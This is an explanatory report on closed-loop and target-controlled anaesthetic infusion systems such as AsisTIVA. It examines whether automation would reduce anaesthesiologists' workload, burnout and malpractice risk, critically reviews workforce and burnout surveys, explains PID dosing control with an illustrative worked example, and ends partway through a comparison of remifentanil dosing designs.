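# Automated Anaesthetic Infusion and the Workload, Burnout and Malpractice Risk of Anaesthesiologists

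## What is being delegated, and the argument for delegating it

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced unconsciousness that allows a patient to undergo surgery. It has three components: hypnosis (unconsciousness), analgesia (a blunted response to pain) and muscle relaxation. An anaesthesiologist (a physician called an anaesthetist in Britain) can produce all three by using syringe pumps to infuse drugs into a vein. A common combination is propofol for hypnosis, the short-acting opioid remifentanil for analgesia, and rocuronium for relaxation.

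Patients differ in how much of each drug they need, and the need changes as the surgeon cuts, pauses and sews, so a person or a machine has to keep adjusting the pump rates. *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Closed Loop Devices* (Wingert, Lee and Cannesson, 2021) traces this kind of automation to the 1950s, when Bickford and others used patients' brain waves to control the delivery of an anaesthetic vapour. Supporters now present automated infusion as a way to reduce the workload of an overstretched specialty and protect patients. If they are right, it might also reduce burnout (a work-related state of emotional exhaustion, detachment from patients and a low sense of accomplishment) and malpractice claims.

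### Manual, target-controlled and closed-loop infusion

In a manual infusion, the clinician sets a rate, watches the patient, and changes the rate when the patient seems too lightly or too deeply anaesthetised. The pump runs at the set rate until someone changes it.

Target-controlled infusion (TCI) delegates dose calculations to the pump. The clinician chooses a target drug concentration in the blood or brain, and software calculates the first dose and later infusion rates using a model of how the body distributes and clears the drug. The pump receives no measurements from the patient, which is why Wingert and colleagues class TCI as "open loop". It therefore cannot detect when a patient's response to the drug differs from the model's prediction. Zaouter, Joosten and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia*, count this as a major limitation, particularly for patients with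 extreme body proportions.

In a closed-loop infusion, a sensor measures the patient's response, a controller compares the reading with a target, and the pump repeatedly adjusts its rate to reduce the difference. In manual care, the clinician closes this loop, which *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) compares to driving with the cruise control switched off. The clinician still sets the target for a closed-loop infusion. Zaouter and colleagues knew of no system in clinical anaesthesia that both chose a target and adjusted treatment to reach it.

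For hypnosis, the sensor is usually a strip of electrodes on the forehead, and the measured value is the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor computes from brain waves. A BIS of 0 corresponds to a flat trace and 100 to full wakefulness. The usual range for general anaesthesia is 40 to 60.

### One operation, task by task

AsisTIVA, software from the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, is a good example of automated anaesthetic infusion. Minote, Kakuta and Tanaka (2025), who used it at Tokushima University, describe it as the only automated program so far to become both practical and commercially viable. Its main trial, *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned 123 patients at five Japanese hospitals either to the software or to anaesthesiologists who adjusted the drugs themselves,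 using TCI for the propofol.

Before giving any drug, an anaesthesiologist interviews the patient and obtains consent. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists' *Patient's Guide to Anesthesia* lists typical questions about asthma, allergies, loose teeth and how wide the mouth opens. The answers shape the plan, including whether automation is an option. The *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022) from PMDA, the Japanese regulator, restricts the software to adults and excludes the sickest patients (class 4 and above on the six-class scale of the American Society of Anesthesiologists), pregnant patients, cardiovascular surgery and operations under deliberate cooling.

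Induction is the phase when the patient is put to sleep. In the automated arm of the trial, remifentanil started first, propofol followed about five minutes later, and then rocuronium. An anaesthesiologist put a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe by hand, without the software. Feedback control of the drugs began only once the muscles had relaxed. The version that PMDA reviewed also has programmed induction doses, in which propofol runs at a set rate until the BIS falls below a threshold or a time limit runs out. This is closer to a fixed programme with a stopping rule than to continuous adjustment. Somebody must also load the right syringe into the right pump. According to PMDA, staff had set up the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in reverse order for one patient, and the investigators left that patient out of the efficacy analysis.

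Maintenance, the phase in which the surgeon operates, is where most of the delegation happens. An anaesthesiologist in the manual arm had three settings to keep adjusting:

- the propofol target, to hold the BIS between 35 and 55;
- the remifentanil rate, by blood pressure and heart rate;
- the rocuronium rate, to hold the "train-of-four count" at 1. A monitor sends four small electrical pulses to a nerve and counts the twitches, so 4 means the least relaxation and 0 the most.

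In the automated arm, the software made all of these changes. It targeted a BIS of 45 and a count of 1. Because no pain monitor is in wide clinical use, it calculated the remifentanil dose from the drug's synergy with propofol.

A clinician using AsisTIVA still replaces lost blood, gives fluids, supports the blood pressure and runs the ventilator in the ordinary way, although research groups have built separate closed loops for several of these jobs. The clinician also performs any nerve blocks and epidurals, which numb part of the body and so reduce the need for the other drugs. Nagata and colleagues excluded patients who were due to have either because nobody had yet verified that the system stayed stable with these techniques. They also note that an anaesthesiologist who talks to the surgeon knows when a painful step is coming, whereas the software can respond only after the patient has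 reacted. If a sensor fails or a line comes loose, the anaesthesiologist has to notice and take over at once, so Nagata and colleagues want the system watched continuously.

During emergence, when the patient is woken, the clinician decides when to stop the drugs, reverses the muscle relaxant, and judges whether the patient is breathing well enough to do without the tube. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* points out that even the change between automatic and other modes at induction and emergence is manual. After emergence, people also handle the handover to the recovery room and treat pain and nausea.

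The delegated task is limited to repeated dose changes during maintenance and some of the dosing at induction. Nihon Kohden applied under the name "Robotic Anesthesia Software", but PMDA intervened because it thought the name might suggest a replacement for anaesthesiologists. The name became "Syringe Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia". Nagata and colleagues write that they set out to show only that the software was no worse than anaesthesiologists, to avoid anxiety about lost jobs.

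### The care team

In the operation above, an anaesthesiologist was at one patient's side. In the United States and some other countries, the work is often split. An in-room clinician, such as a nurse anaesthetist, anaesthesia assistant or trainee, stays with the patient throughout, while one anaesthesiologist oversees several operations at once. The number of operations each anaesthesiologist oversees is called the supervision ratio. *Good, bad news for anesthesia in 2026*, an article in the American trade publication Becker's ASC, reports that staff shortages are pushing hospitals and surgery centres to rely more on such teams.

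This arrangement complicates any claim that automation relieves anaesthesiologists, because the in-room clinician normally adjusts the pumps in a supervised room. Automation there would relieve the nurse anaesthetist first. The supervising anaesthesiologist's workload consists of moving between rooms, being present at the critical moments and being responsible for what happens in all of them. A steadier propofol infusion affects that workload only indirectly.

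### The argument for delegation

The full argument for delegation links pump adjustments to malpractice claims. Several writers each supply one or two steps, which together make up most of the argument, and readers have to infer the rest.

| Step | Claim | Evidence that could test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Software changes the doses, so clinicians make fewer adjustments by hand. | Counts of manual adjustments in randomised trials |
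| 2 | Fewer adjustments mean a lower workload. | Observers timing clinicians' tasks; workload ratings; performance on a second task during surgery |
| 3 | A lower workload means less burnout. | Burnout surveys before and after a department adopts automation, alongside departments that do not |
| 4 | Steadier dosing and less tired clinicians mean fewer injured patients. | Trials that count complications; hospital records for rare harms |
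| 5 | Fewer injuries mean fewer malpractice claims. | Files of closed claims (those settled, dropped or decided), sorted by cause of injury |

The most common argument for delegation is that it reduces workload. In *The Future of Anesthesia*, published in the newsletter of the US-based Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, of which Cole is president, Cole, Cannesson and Warner (2025) expect closed loops to take over "simple, repetitive tasks" and let clinicians spend "more time on situational awareness and total patient care". Wingert and colleagues see "immense promise" in the reduction of workload. A fair test would have to count the work that automation adds as well as the work it removes. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* (2025) describes the anaesthesiologist's role as shifting from giving drugs by hand to overseeing a system. Overseeing also takes effort, because someone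 has to check the signal, answer the alarms and judge whether the software is working properly.

The advocates are vaguer about burnout. Cole and colleagues write that new technologies, including closed loops, "reduce cognitive burden, enhance professional fulfillment" and attract talent to the specialty. Professional fulfilment is the closest they come to discussing burnout, and they offer no data for it. It is also unclear what wears anaesthesiologists out. Nihon Kohden developed its software because of a shortage of anaesthesiologists and long working hours, according to PMDA's summary of its application. Japan has about 11,700 anaesthesiologists for about 2.38 million operations under general anaesthesia a year, or roughly 200 each, and the shortage is worst outside the cities. But software that needs an anaesthesiologist's continuous attention does not shorten shifts. It might make the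 hours less tiring, which is a smaller benefit and harder to detect in a survey.

The patient-safety claim has two separate sources, steadier dosing and relief from repetitive work. Steadier dosing might prevent harm even if the clinician were as busy as before, though Cole and colleagues say only that more time in the optimal zone should reduce complications "in theory". Zaouter and colleagues put more weight on the clinician. They write that people lose vigilance when they repeat trivial tasks, and that clinicians suffer from "fatigue, boredom, and bias". That is a sensible reason to automate, but watching a pump that seldom errs is also monotonous. In *Objective of Development of Robotic Anesthesia System(Dogen Project)*, Shigemi (2021), one of AsisTIVA's developers, expects less human error, safer patients and lower medical costs.

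The last step, from safer patients to fewer claims, is an inference. Cole and colleagues and Zaouter and colleagues argue only that patients would be safer. Trials are too small to test the step. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*, a news summary, describes a meta-analysis that pooled 17 randomised trials with 1,898 patients, which is enough to measure how steadily a machine holds a target but far too few to count rare injuries or lawsuits. The step also depends on how many claims arise from dosing. A patient injured by a misplaced breathing tube or a nerve block would have the same claim with or without automation. Cole also accepts that the anaesthesiologist would still be answerable for the machine's doses, writing in Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Closing the Loop on Perioperative Safety* that "Automation redistributes work; it does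 not redistribute responsibility".

Some of these writers have a financial stake in the technology. Cannesson consults for Edwards Lifesciences/BD and Masimo, co-owns Sironis and Perceptive Medical, and receives royalties from Edwards Lifesciences/BD and Sironis. Cole and Warner declare no conflicts. Among Zaouter's co-authors, Rinehart has an ownership interest in Sironis, which licensed a closed-loop fluid system to Edwards, and Joosten consults for Edwards and two other companies. Struys's department received grants from several device and drug companies, while Zaouter and Hemmerling declare no interests. The articles also have close editorial ties. Cannesson co-wrote the ones with Cole and Warner, with Wingert and Lee, and with Seger, and he was the journal editor who handled the review by Zaouter and colleagues. Their agreement about workload is therefore weaker evidence than four independent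 opinions would be.

The argument also assumes that nobody will fill the freed time with more patients, a premise its proponents tend to leave out. But Cole writes in Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management that, as shortages worsen, supporting technologies will fill gaps by "extending the reach of skilled clinicians". The most natural way to extend a clinician's reach is to give that clinician more patients. Matthew Sherrer, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and the consultant Martin Nowak describe the conflict openly on the medical commentary site KevinMD (2024). Clinicians expect technology to free their hands, eyes and brains for the patient in front of them. Hospital finance chiefs, who are paying ever larger subsidies for anaesthesia services, want "an efficient workforce", and one of them has named generative AI as a tool for managing it.

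Researchers could test which expectation is correct by using staffing records to compare the number of operations each anaesthesiologist covers before and after a hospital adopts automation. If the supervision ratio rises, an anaesthesiologist's daily workload could increase even if automation reduces the work in each operation.

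## Surveys of staff shortages and burnout among anaesthesiologists

Advocates of automated infusion assume that there are too few anaesthesiologists and that they have too much work. Workforce statistics and surveys support this, though less firmly than the most quoted figures suggest. They also point to causes of burnout that have little to do with adjusting infusion pumps.

### How large the shortage is

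The United States had 48,532 active anaesthesiologists in 2023, 43,755 of them treating patients, according to *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that forecasts the supply of and demand for health workers. HRSA's December 2025 forecast, which Becker's Physician Leadership's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038* lists by specialty, puts the supply of anaesthesiologists at 83% of demand in 2038. A year earlier, HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) put it at 86% in 2037. The three-point difference is weak evidence of a worsening shortage, because HRSA's forecasts can change considerably between editions. Its long-range forecast of the shortage for all physicians fell by a quarter between the same two editions, from 187,130 to 141,160. HRSA also assumes that doctors will keep training,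 working and retiring at current rates.

By contrast, HRSA's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) forecasts a surplus of nurse anaesthetists, with supply at 102% of demand in 2028 and 113% in 2038. If both forecasts are right, the country will have enough nurse anaesthetists to stay with patients but too few physicians to supervise them. Since nurse anaesthetists usually adjust the pumps in supervised rooms, automated infusion would then save labour mainly for the group in surplus. Hospitals would have a reason to have each anaesthesiologist supervise more rooms with or without the software.

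Firms that supply temporary staff also publish forecasts, and they profit when hospitals expect a shortage. One of them, Medicus Healthcare Solutions, projects a shortage of 3,720 full-time anaesthesiologists in 2026 and 8,140 in 2031, according to Becker's ASC Review's *15 numbers to know on the anesthesia workforce shortage*. It also projects that in 2026 metropolitan areas will have 2,540 more anaesthesiologists than they need and the rest of the country will have 6,260 too few, so the problem is partly where anaesthesiologists work. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Anesthesia provider shortage by the numbers* cites an older Medicus forecast of 12,500 too few anaesthesiologists by 2033, but Becker's ASC Review's *Why the anesthesia pipeline is failing* gives the same number and year for a shortage of nurse anaesthetists. At least one of these two articles probably contains a copying error.

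The American shortage has grown even though the workforce has also grown. In *Closing the Chasm* (2024), Amr Abouleish and colleagues blame a surge in demand, especially for procedures outside operating rooms. Moura (2024) summarises their figures in *Breaking down the anesthesia workforce imbalance, strategies to address crisis*. Between 2018 and 2023, the anaesthesia workforce grew by about 18% and the number of surgical specialists by only 3%, but the number of specialists who work outside operating rooms grew by 26%. About 5,200 anaesthesia professionals entered the workforce in 2023 and nearly 4,800 left it. The short-term remedies that Abouleish and colleagues propose include higher supervision ratios and the automation of "low-value tasks", although higher ratios could use up whatever time automation frees.

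*Short- and Long-Term Solutions Needed to Respond to Critical Workforce Imbalance* (2024), the American Society of Anesthesiologists' press release about that article, reports that the share of facilities with a shortage rose from 35% in early 2020 to 78% in late 2022. This widely repeated statistic needs correction because the dates and percentages match two surveys of individual anaesthesiologists, discussed below, in which 35.1% and then 78.4% reported a shortage at work. Several respondents may work at the same hospital, so these percentages do not measure the share of hospitals with a shortage.

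In Britain, the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *RCoA Workforce Census 2025* (2026) found a shortage of 2,256 consultants and other senior anaesthetists, or 16% of the number needed. The shortage was 1,483 in 2020. The college asks the clinical leaders of each hospital how many funded posts are vacant and how many additional staff they would need to meet demand (Royal College of Anaesthetists, 2025). Vacant posts account for 908 of the total. The other 1,348, about 60%, are additional staff whom the leaders judged necessary but for whom their hospitals have no funding.

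The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *UK State of the Nation report 2026 launched* (2026) estimates that the shortage prevents up to 1.5 million operations and procedures a year. Multiplying the shortfall by the average caseload in the census, 651 a year, gives almost the same number. The estimate therefore probably assumes that every missing anaesthetist would work at the average rate and that a lack of beds, nurses or surgeons would not limit the number of cases. The average caseload also includes patients in intensive care.

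These are shortages by the standards of rich countries. The World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists once estimated that the world needed over 136,000 more anaesthesiologists to give every country 5 per 100,000 people, according to *Migration and Workforce Planning in Medicine with Special Focus on Anesthesiology*. The United States has about 16 per 100,000. *The Global Anesthesia Workforce Survey* (2024) found that the global workforce has grown since then, but the number of anaesthesiologists per head did not rise in high-income countries, low-income countries or the African region.

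### How the surveys measure burnout

The standard questionnaire is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which has 22 statements about feelings at work. Nine concern emotional exhaustion, five depersonalisation (a callous or detached attitude to patients), and eight personal accomplishment. Respondents rate how often they have each feeling, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day), and researchers add up the ratings within each group.

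The inventory treats burnout as a matter of degree, so anyone who wants to report a percentage has to choose a cut-off. Afonso, Cadwell and colleagues (2024), in *U.S. Attending Anesthesiologist Burnout in the Postpandemic Era*, followed earlier studies of American physicians and used two definitions:

- "High risk for burnout" means a score of at least 27 out of 54 for emotional exhaustion, or at least 10 out of 30 for depersonalisation, or both.
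- "Burnout syndrome" means both of those high scores together with a score of 33 or less, out of 48, for personal accomplishment.

The first definition is easy to meet. Someone who has each of the nine feelings of exhaustion a few times a month scores 27, and someone who has each of the five feelings of detachment about once a month scores 10. Either score is enough. The name is also misleading, because the category describes symptoms a person already has and does not predict anything. Burnout syndrome is a much stricter test and is closer to what most people mean by burnout.

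Afonso's team surveyed attending (fully trained) anaesthesiologists who belonged to the American Society of Anesthesiologists in March 2020, just before the pandemic escalated, and again in November 2022. The share at high risk of burnout rose from 59.2% to 67.7%, and the share with burnout syndrome rose from 13.8% to 18.9%.

Two later surveys give lower figures. The American Medical Association's *Physician burnout rates are falling, specialty gaps remain* reports that 39.2% of anaesthesiologists had at least one symptom of burnout in 2025, compared with 41.9% of all physicians. In the UK, the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Anaesthetic Workforce Census 2025* found that 16% of anaesthetic staff felt burnt out to a high degree and 6% to a very high degree.

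| Survey | Who replied | What counted as burnout | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afonso and colleagues, March 2020 | 3,898 US attending anaesthesiologists, 13.6% of those invited | Maslach inventory: high risk / burnout syndrome | 59.2% / 13.8% |
| Afonso and colleagues, November 2022 | 2,698 US attending anaesthesiologists, 10.9% of those invited | The same | 67.7% / 18.9% |
| American Medical Association, 2025 | Nearly 19,000 physicians of all specialties at 106 US health systems | At least one symptom | 39.2% of anaesthesiologists |
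| Royal College of Anaesthetists, March to May 2025 | 2,797 UK anaesthetic staff, including trainees, 15% of those invited | One question about how burnt out the respondent feels | 16% high, 6% very high |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap comes from where each survey sets its threshold for burnout. In the British census, 16% of consultants, the nearest equivalent of American attendings, felt burnt out to a high degree (12%) or a very high degree (4%). Another 30% felt "somewhat" burnt out, and counting them would raise the rate to 46%. The census used one question, copied from the inventory of the General Medical Council, the British regulator of doctors, and neither 16% nor 46% corresponds to a Maslach category.

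The surveys also reached different people. Afonso's team invited members of a professional society who had agreed to receive research surveys. The American Medical Association (AMA) drew its replies from 106 health systems that had chosen to measure staff well-being, and it had recognised 34 of them for their efforts to improve it. Physicians in these systems may have better well-being than average. The British sample includes trainees and locally employed doctors (those on a hospital's own contracts, outside the national training scheme and the permanent senior grades). Locally employed doctors fared worst, with 31% reporting high or very high burnout, nearly twice the share among consultants.

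The AMA also ranks anaesthesiology inconsistently. Its press release places the specialty among the five with the lowest burnout, but Berg (2025), in *These 9 physician specialties report highest burnout rates*, an article on the AMA's news site, lists six specialties as the lowest and leaves anaesthesiology out. Those six range from 23.3% for infectious diseases to 31.6% for psychiatry. Anaesthesiology's rate is well above these, at 39.2%, and only 2.7 percentage points below the average for all physicians. The AMA also groups anaesthesiology with emergency medicine and radiology as "hospital-based", and that group did worse than physicians overall on three of five measures. Its job satisfaction was 74.8%, the lowest of any group. Since emergency medicine had the highest burnout rate of any specialty and radiology was also above average, the group's results may be a poor guide to anaesthesiologists.

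The rise between 2020 and 2022 looks better supported, because the same team asked similar people the same 22 questions. The 95% confidence intervals for high risk, 57.6% to 60.7% in 2020 and 65.9% to 69.5% in 2022, do not overlap. But confidence intervals account only for random sampling error, and these samples consisted of whoever chose to answer. Respondents at high risk made up about 8.0% of everyone invited in 2020 and 7.4% in 2022. If burnout had stayed level while anaesthesiologists without burnout became less likely to respond, the published rate would still have risen.

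Afonso and colleagues compared their 2022 sample with the society's membership. Respondents had a median age of 50, against 48 for the membership, and 33.2% were women, against 29.6%. The sample was therefore similar to the membership in age and sex, but the society has no record of how burnt out the non-respondents were, so the results could be biased in either direction. Exhausted people may ignore a 46-question survey, or they may welcome the chance to complain. The team also notes that some of the most stressed anaesthesiologists may have left the profession between the two surveys. That would make the true rise in burnout larger than the measured one.

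The college weighted its British results so that each staff group counted in proportion to its real size. This corrects for having too many consultants in the sample, but not for any differences between the consultants who responded and those who didn't. The college warns that people with strong views may have been more likely to take part.

Some increase after March 2020 is still plausible, because physicians in general reported one. Afonso and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of American physicians at high risk of burnout rose from 38.2% in 2020 to 62.8% at the end of 2021. *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026) reports that the AMA's figure for all specialties fell from 48.2% in 2023 to 41.9% in 2025. Burnout among anaesthesiologists may have followed the same path, but comparing the 67.7% of 2022 with the 39.2% of 2025 cannot establish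 this, because both the questions and the samples changed.

### What goes with burnout

Afonso's team used the 2022 replies to find which circumstances were associated with being at high risk, holding the other measured circumstances constant. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds are the share of people with a condition divided by the share without it, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

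| Circumstance | Odds ratio for high risk of burnout (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Little or no support at work, compared with a lot | 9.2 (7.0 to 12.1) |
| Moderate support at work, compared with a lot | 2.86 (2.19 to 3.72) |
| At least moderate staffing shortages | 1.96 (1.57 to 2.43) |
| Working more than 40 hours a week | 1.80 (1.38 to 2.34) |
| Little or no support at home, compared with a lot | 1.63 (1.26 to 2.12) |
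| Each additional year since training | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.99) |

An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so 9.2 does not mean that unsupported anaesthesiologists were nine times as likely to be at high risk. If 40% of the well-supported group were at high risk (odds of 0.67), the share in the unsupported group would be 86% (odds of 6.1), a little over twice as high. For staffing, with an odds ratio of 1.96 and the same 40% starting point, the share would be 57%.

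Support at work was also the strongest correlate of burnout syndrome, with an odds ratio of 6.3, compared with 1.52 for long hours. Staffing shortages do not appear among the independent factors for the syndrome in 2022, perhaps because 78.4% of respondents reported a shortage, which left few without one for comparison.

Regional results weakly support the same conclusion. The region comprising Kentucky, Tennessee, Mississippi and Alabama had the country's highest share of respondents at high risk of burnout (78.2%). Shortages were no more common there than elsewhere (77.4% against 78.4%), but more respondents felt they had little or no support at work (59.7% against 51.8%). The region had only 124 respondents, so the difference in support could be due to chance.

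The survey cannot show that lack of support causes burnout, because it asked about both at the same time. Burnout may lead people to see colleagues and managers as unhelpful, and a low mood on the day could make the answers to both questions more negative. The staffing result has a similar weakness, since the survey recorded whether people perceived a shortage without checking the rota.

Afonso and colleagues describe a "vicious cycle" in which shortages cause burnout and burnt-out staff leave. In 2022, 36.0% of respondents thought they were likely to leave their job within two years. Of these, 78.5% were at high risk of burnout, compared with 55.7% of those unlikely to leave. This is consistent with a cycle, but people who expect to leave may stay, and those who move to another hospital do not reduce the number of anaesthesiologists. In the British census, 19% expected to leave the National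 Health Service within five years, and 62% of them gave retirement as a reason.

### What anaesthesiologists ask for

Respondents to the 2022 survey also said which changes would help with burnout. The most common answer was adequate staffing (69.1% of respondents), followed by better workplace morale or culture (55.9%), higher pay (53.5%), fewer weekly hours (52.8%), more flexible schedules (51.7%) and better support from leadership (51.3%).

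Afonso and colleagues note that anaesthesiologists were less likely than other physicians to think that more efficient electronic records would help. They suggest that anaesthesia record systems suit the work better than general ones, and that anaesthesiologists seldom have to answer patients' messages after hours. British anaesthetists are less content with their technology, and 60% in the census were dissatisfied with their computer and IT systems, more than with anything else. But those who might leave for reasons other than retirement asked mainly for better pay (66%), followed by career progression or training (34%) and flexible working (27%).

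Automated infusion would not obviously provide any of these things. It adds no colleagues and does not shorten the working day. Only 24% of British consultants said they had time to eat or drink every day, or almost every day, at the hospital. An anaesthesiologist who is the only person supervising a machine that holds the BIS steady still cannot leave for lunch. Software could make a short-staffed rota adequate if each anaesthesiologist covered more patients, but that carries risks for the patients and might leave the anaesthesiologist feeling less supported.

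Less tiring hours might still reduce emotional exhaustion, even if nobody thinks of dose changes as the problem. These surveys neither support nor rule out that possibility, because none of them seems to have covered adjusting drugs. Afonso and colleagues report asking about workplace, specialty, hours, staffing, support, caring duties, career plans and opinions of possible improvements. The British findings concern matters such as IT, pension tax, parking, food, safety and teamwork. The AMA invited physicians to name their own sources of stress, and they mainly cited poor electronic records, concerns about leadership, inadequate staffing and administrative work. However, those replies pool all specialties, and most physicians never adjust an anaesthetic.

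Respondents could not choose a cause or remedy that they were not offered, so the omission of titration (the repeated adjustment of doses) is not evidence that it is harmless. But advocates of automating titration cannot cite these burnout rates as evidence that it would help. The way Afonso's team chose its questions is weak evidence against them. The team drew on the strongest predictors from 2020 and on a review of the burnout literature, where a common complaint about titration would probably have appeared. However, the Maslach inventory took up 22 of the 46 questions, and the team acknowledges that this limited what else it could ask.

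A future survey could fill the gap with two questions, on how much of the day respondents spend adjusting infusions and how tiring they find it. It would need to separate anaesthesiologists who adjust infusions themselves from those who supervise others, because an average across both groups could hide a burden on the first.

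## How a closed-loop system sets the infusion rate

A closed-loop system repeatedly measures the patient's response, compares it with a target and calculates the dose throughout the operation. The calculation can be simple enough to do by hand, but getting the dose right is difficult because the drug takes minutes to work, patients respond differently to the same dose, and some readings are wrong.

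### One cycle, step by step

Schiavo, Padula and colleagues (2020), in *First experiments of anesthesia control with optimized PID tuning*, describe a system at a hospital in Brescia, Italy, which they later named ACTIVA. Its cycle has six steps:

1. A monitor sends a BIS value every second, along with a signal-quality score, the heart rate, the blood pressure and the oxygen level.
2. Software averages the last eight BIS readings to reduce noise. One false reading of 90 among seven readings of 50 raises the average only to 55, but a false value that lasts eight seconds gets through in full.
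3. The software compares the average with the target, which is 50.
4. A controller (the formula or program that chooses the dose) turns the difference into infusion rates for propofol and remifentanil. It recalculates them every second.
5. The software sends new rates to the pumps every five seconds, because the team found that the pumps could not follow faster changes. The rates can't exceed the pumps' maximum or fall below zero, since no pump can take a drug back out of the patient.
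6. The drugs reach the brain and change the BIS, and the cycle starts again.

Other systems adjust the infusion less often. *Technical and clinical evaluation of a closed loop TIVA system* (Castellanos Peñaranda, Casas Arroyave and colleagues, 2020) describes a Colombian system that adjusts propofol every 30 seconds. It uses a different brain-wave index, the Patient State Index, which its monitor reports with a 20-second delay.

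### Why the brain lags behind the blood

A pump controls only how much drug enters the vein. The drug then spreads from the blood into muscle, fat and the brain, while the body gradually clears it. *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics* (Raymond, Moussa and colleagues, 2025) treats blood and brain as fast compartments, muscle as about 10 times slower and fat as about 100 times slower.

Drug models call the brain, where propofol acts, the "effect site". If Cp is the concentration in the blood and Ce the concentration at the effect site, then

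dCe/dt = ke0(Cp − Ce)

The left side is the speed at which the brain concentration changes. It equals the gap between the blood and brain concentrations multiplied by a constant, ke0. When the pump raises the blood concentration, the gap widens and drug moves into the brain quickly, then more slowly as the gap closes. If the blood concentration then stays constant, the gap halves every 0.693/ke0 minutes (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2).

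The lag exists because drug molecules need time to pass from the blood into brain tissue and take effect there. Nobody measures the brain concentration during surgery, so researchers choose ke0 to make the model reproduce the observed delay between a change in the drug's blood concentration and a change in the brain waves.

A second equation converts brain concentrations into a BIS value. Raymond, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics*, use an S-shaped curve, which simplifies to

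BIS = E0 / (1 + U^γ)

Here E0 is the patient's BIS when awake, and γ sets how steep the curve is. U is the combined strength of the two drugs. To find it, one divides each drug's brain concentration by the concentration of that drug that would halve the BIS on its own, and adds the two results.

These numbers vary greatly between people. Among the 13 model patients that Schiavo's team used to design its controller, the half-effect concentration of propofol ranges from 4.8 to 13.7 mg/l, and γ from 1.8 to 6.9. The same dose could therefore leave one patient too lightly anaesthetised and another too deeply. According to *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models*, the way a patient distributes and breaks down a drug can also shift considerably within a short time, so a patient's needs can change during the operation. A closed loop can correct for both kinds of variation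 as long as its readings are reliable.

### The PID rule and a worked example

The Brescia system uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in industrial engineering. It calculates the dose from the error e, which is the BIS reading minus the target:

dose = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so even a small error leads to a correction if it persists. This term also keeps the drug running when the error is zero. The derivative term responds to how the error is changing and raises the dose sooner if the BIS is climbing fast. The multipliers Kp, Ki and Kd, called gains, determine how strongly the controller reacts.

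Some systems calculate a pump rate directly, while others change the target concentration of a TCI pump. The example below changes a TCI target. Its gains and ke0 are illustrative and do not come from any product.

Suppose a patient has been steady at a BIS of 50 with a propofol target of 3.0 mg/l. The surgeon makes a cut, and the BIS rises evenly to 62 over two minutes. For simplicity, assume the controller responds only at the end of those two minutes. The error is now 12 points and growing by 6 points a minute. It averaged 6 points over the two minutes, so the accumulated error is 12 point-minutes.

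| Term | Calculation | Change in propofol target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 0.05 × 12 | +0.60 mg/l |
| Integral | 0.01 × 12 | +0.12 mg/l |
| Derivative | 0.03 × 6 | +0.18 mg/l |
| Total | | +0.90 mg/l |

The new target is 3.9 mg/l. If the pump brings the blood to that level at once and ke0 is 0.46 per minute, the brain concentration rises halfway to the target in about 1.5 minutes (0.693/0.46), reaching 3.45 mg/l. After three minutes it is about 3.68 mg/l.

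Before the drug takes effect, the BIS may still be above 50, and a real controller would keep raising the dose. If its gains are too high, it adds so much drug that the BIS later drops well below the target. The controller then cuts the dose too far, and the BIS rises again. If the gains are too low, the patient stays too lightly anaesthetised for longer.

Schiavo's team used a computer to look for a compromise. They simulated all 13 model patients with each set of gains and recorded the largest total deviation from the target in any patient. They then chose the gains that minimised this deviation. They did this once for induction, when the BIS has to fall from 100 to 50, and once for maintenance, when a simulated surgical stimulus adds 10 points for 10 minutes. During an operation, the anaesthesiologist tells the software when to switch from the induction gains to the maintenance gains.

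### Dosing remifentanil without a pain signal

The BIS equation also shows why remifentanil is harder to automate. For a patient with an awake BIS of 100, any combination of the two drugs that makes U equal to 1 gives a BIS of 50. Examples include propofol at three-quarters of its half-effect concentration with remifentanil at one-quarter of its own, and both drugs at half of theirs. The BIS is the same for these mixtures, although one may control pain much better than another.

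Companies sell pain monitors that use heart-rate variability, the pupils or the pulse wave in a finger, but most clinicians still rely on their own judgement. *How is remifentanil dosed without dedicated indicator?* (Aubouin–Pairault, Alamir and colleagues, 2025) investigated what that judgement responds to, using records of 290 operations in Seoul and 541 in Grenoble. Simple models were trained to predict when anaesthesiologists would change the remifentanil target. Apart from the current target, only blood pressure was consistently useful for prediction. High or rising pressure over one to two minutes preceded increases, while low, stable or falling pressure over five to seven minutes preceded decreases. The models were only moderately accurate, scoring 70% to 76% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Blood pressure therefore explains only part of what anaesthesiologists do. They can also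 see what the surgeon is doing, which was not in the models' data.

Designers have dealt with the missing signal in several ways. Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System*, compare three that rely on brain waves alone:

- ACTIVA ties remifentanil to propofol. At its usual ratio of 2, every milligram of propofol comes with 2 micrograms of remifentanil. The anaesthesiologist can set the ratio anywhere from 0.5 to 15.
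- Dual-Loop, a French system, has built-in rules. According to Hemmerling, Taddei and colleagues (2011), in *Robotic Anesthesia*, it changes only the remifentanil when the BIS is slightly off target, and both drugs when the error is larger.
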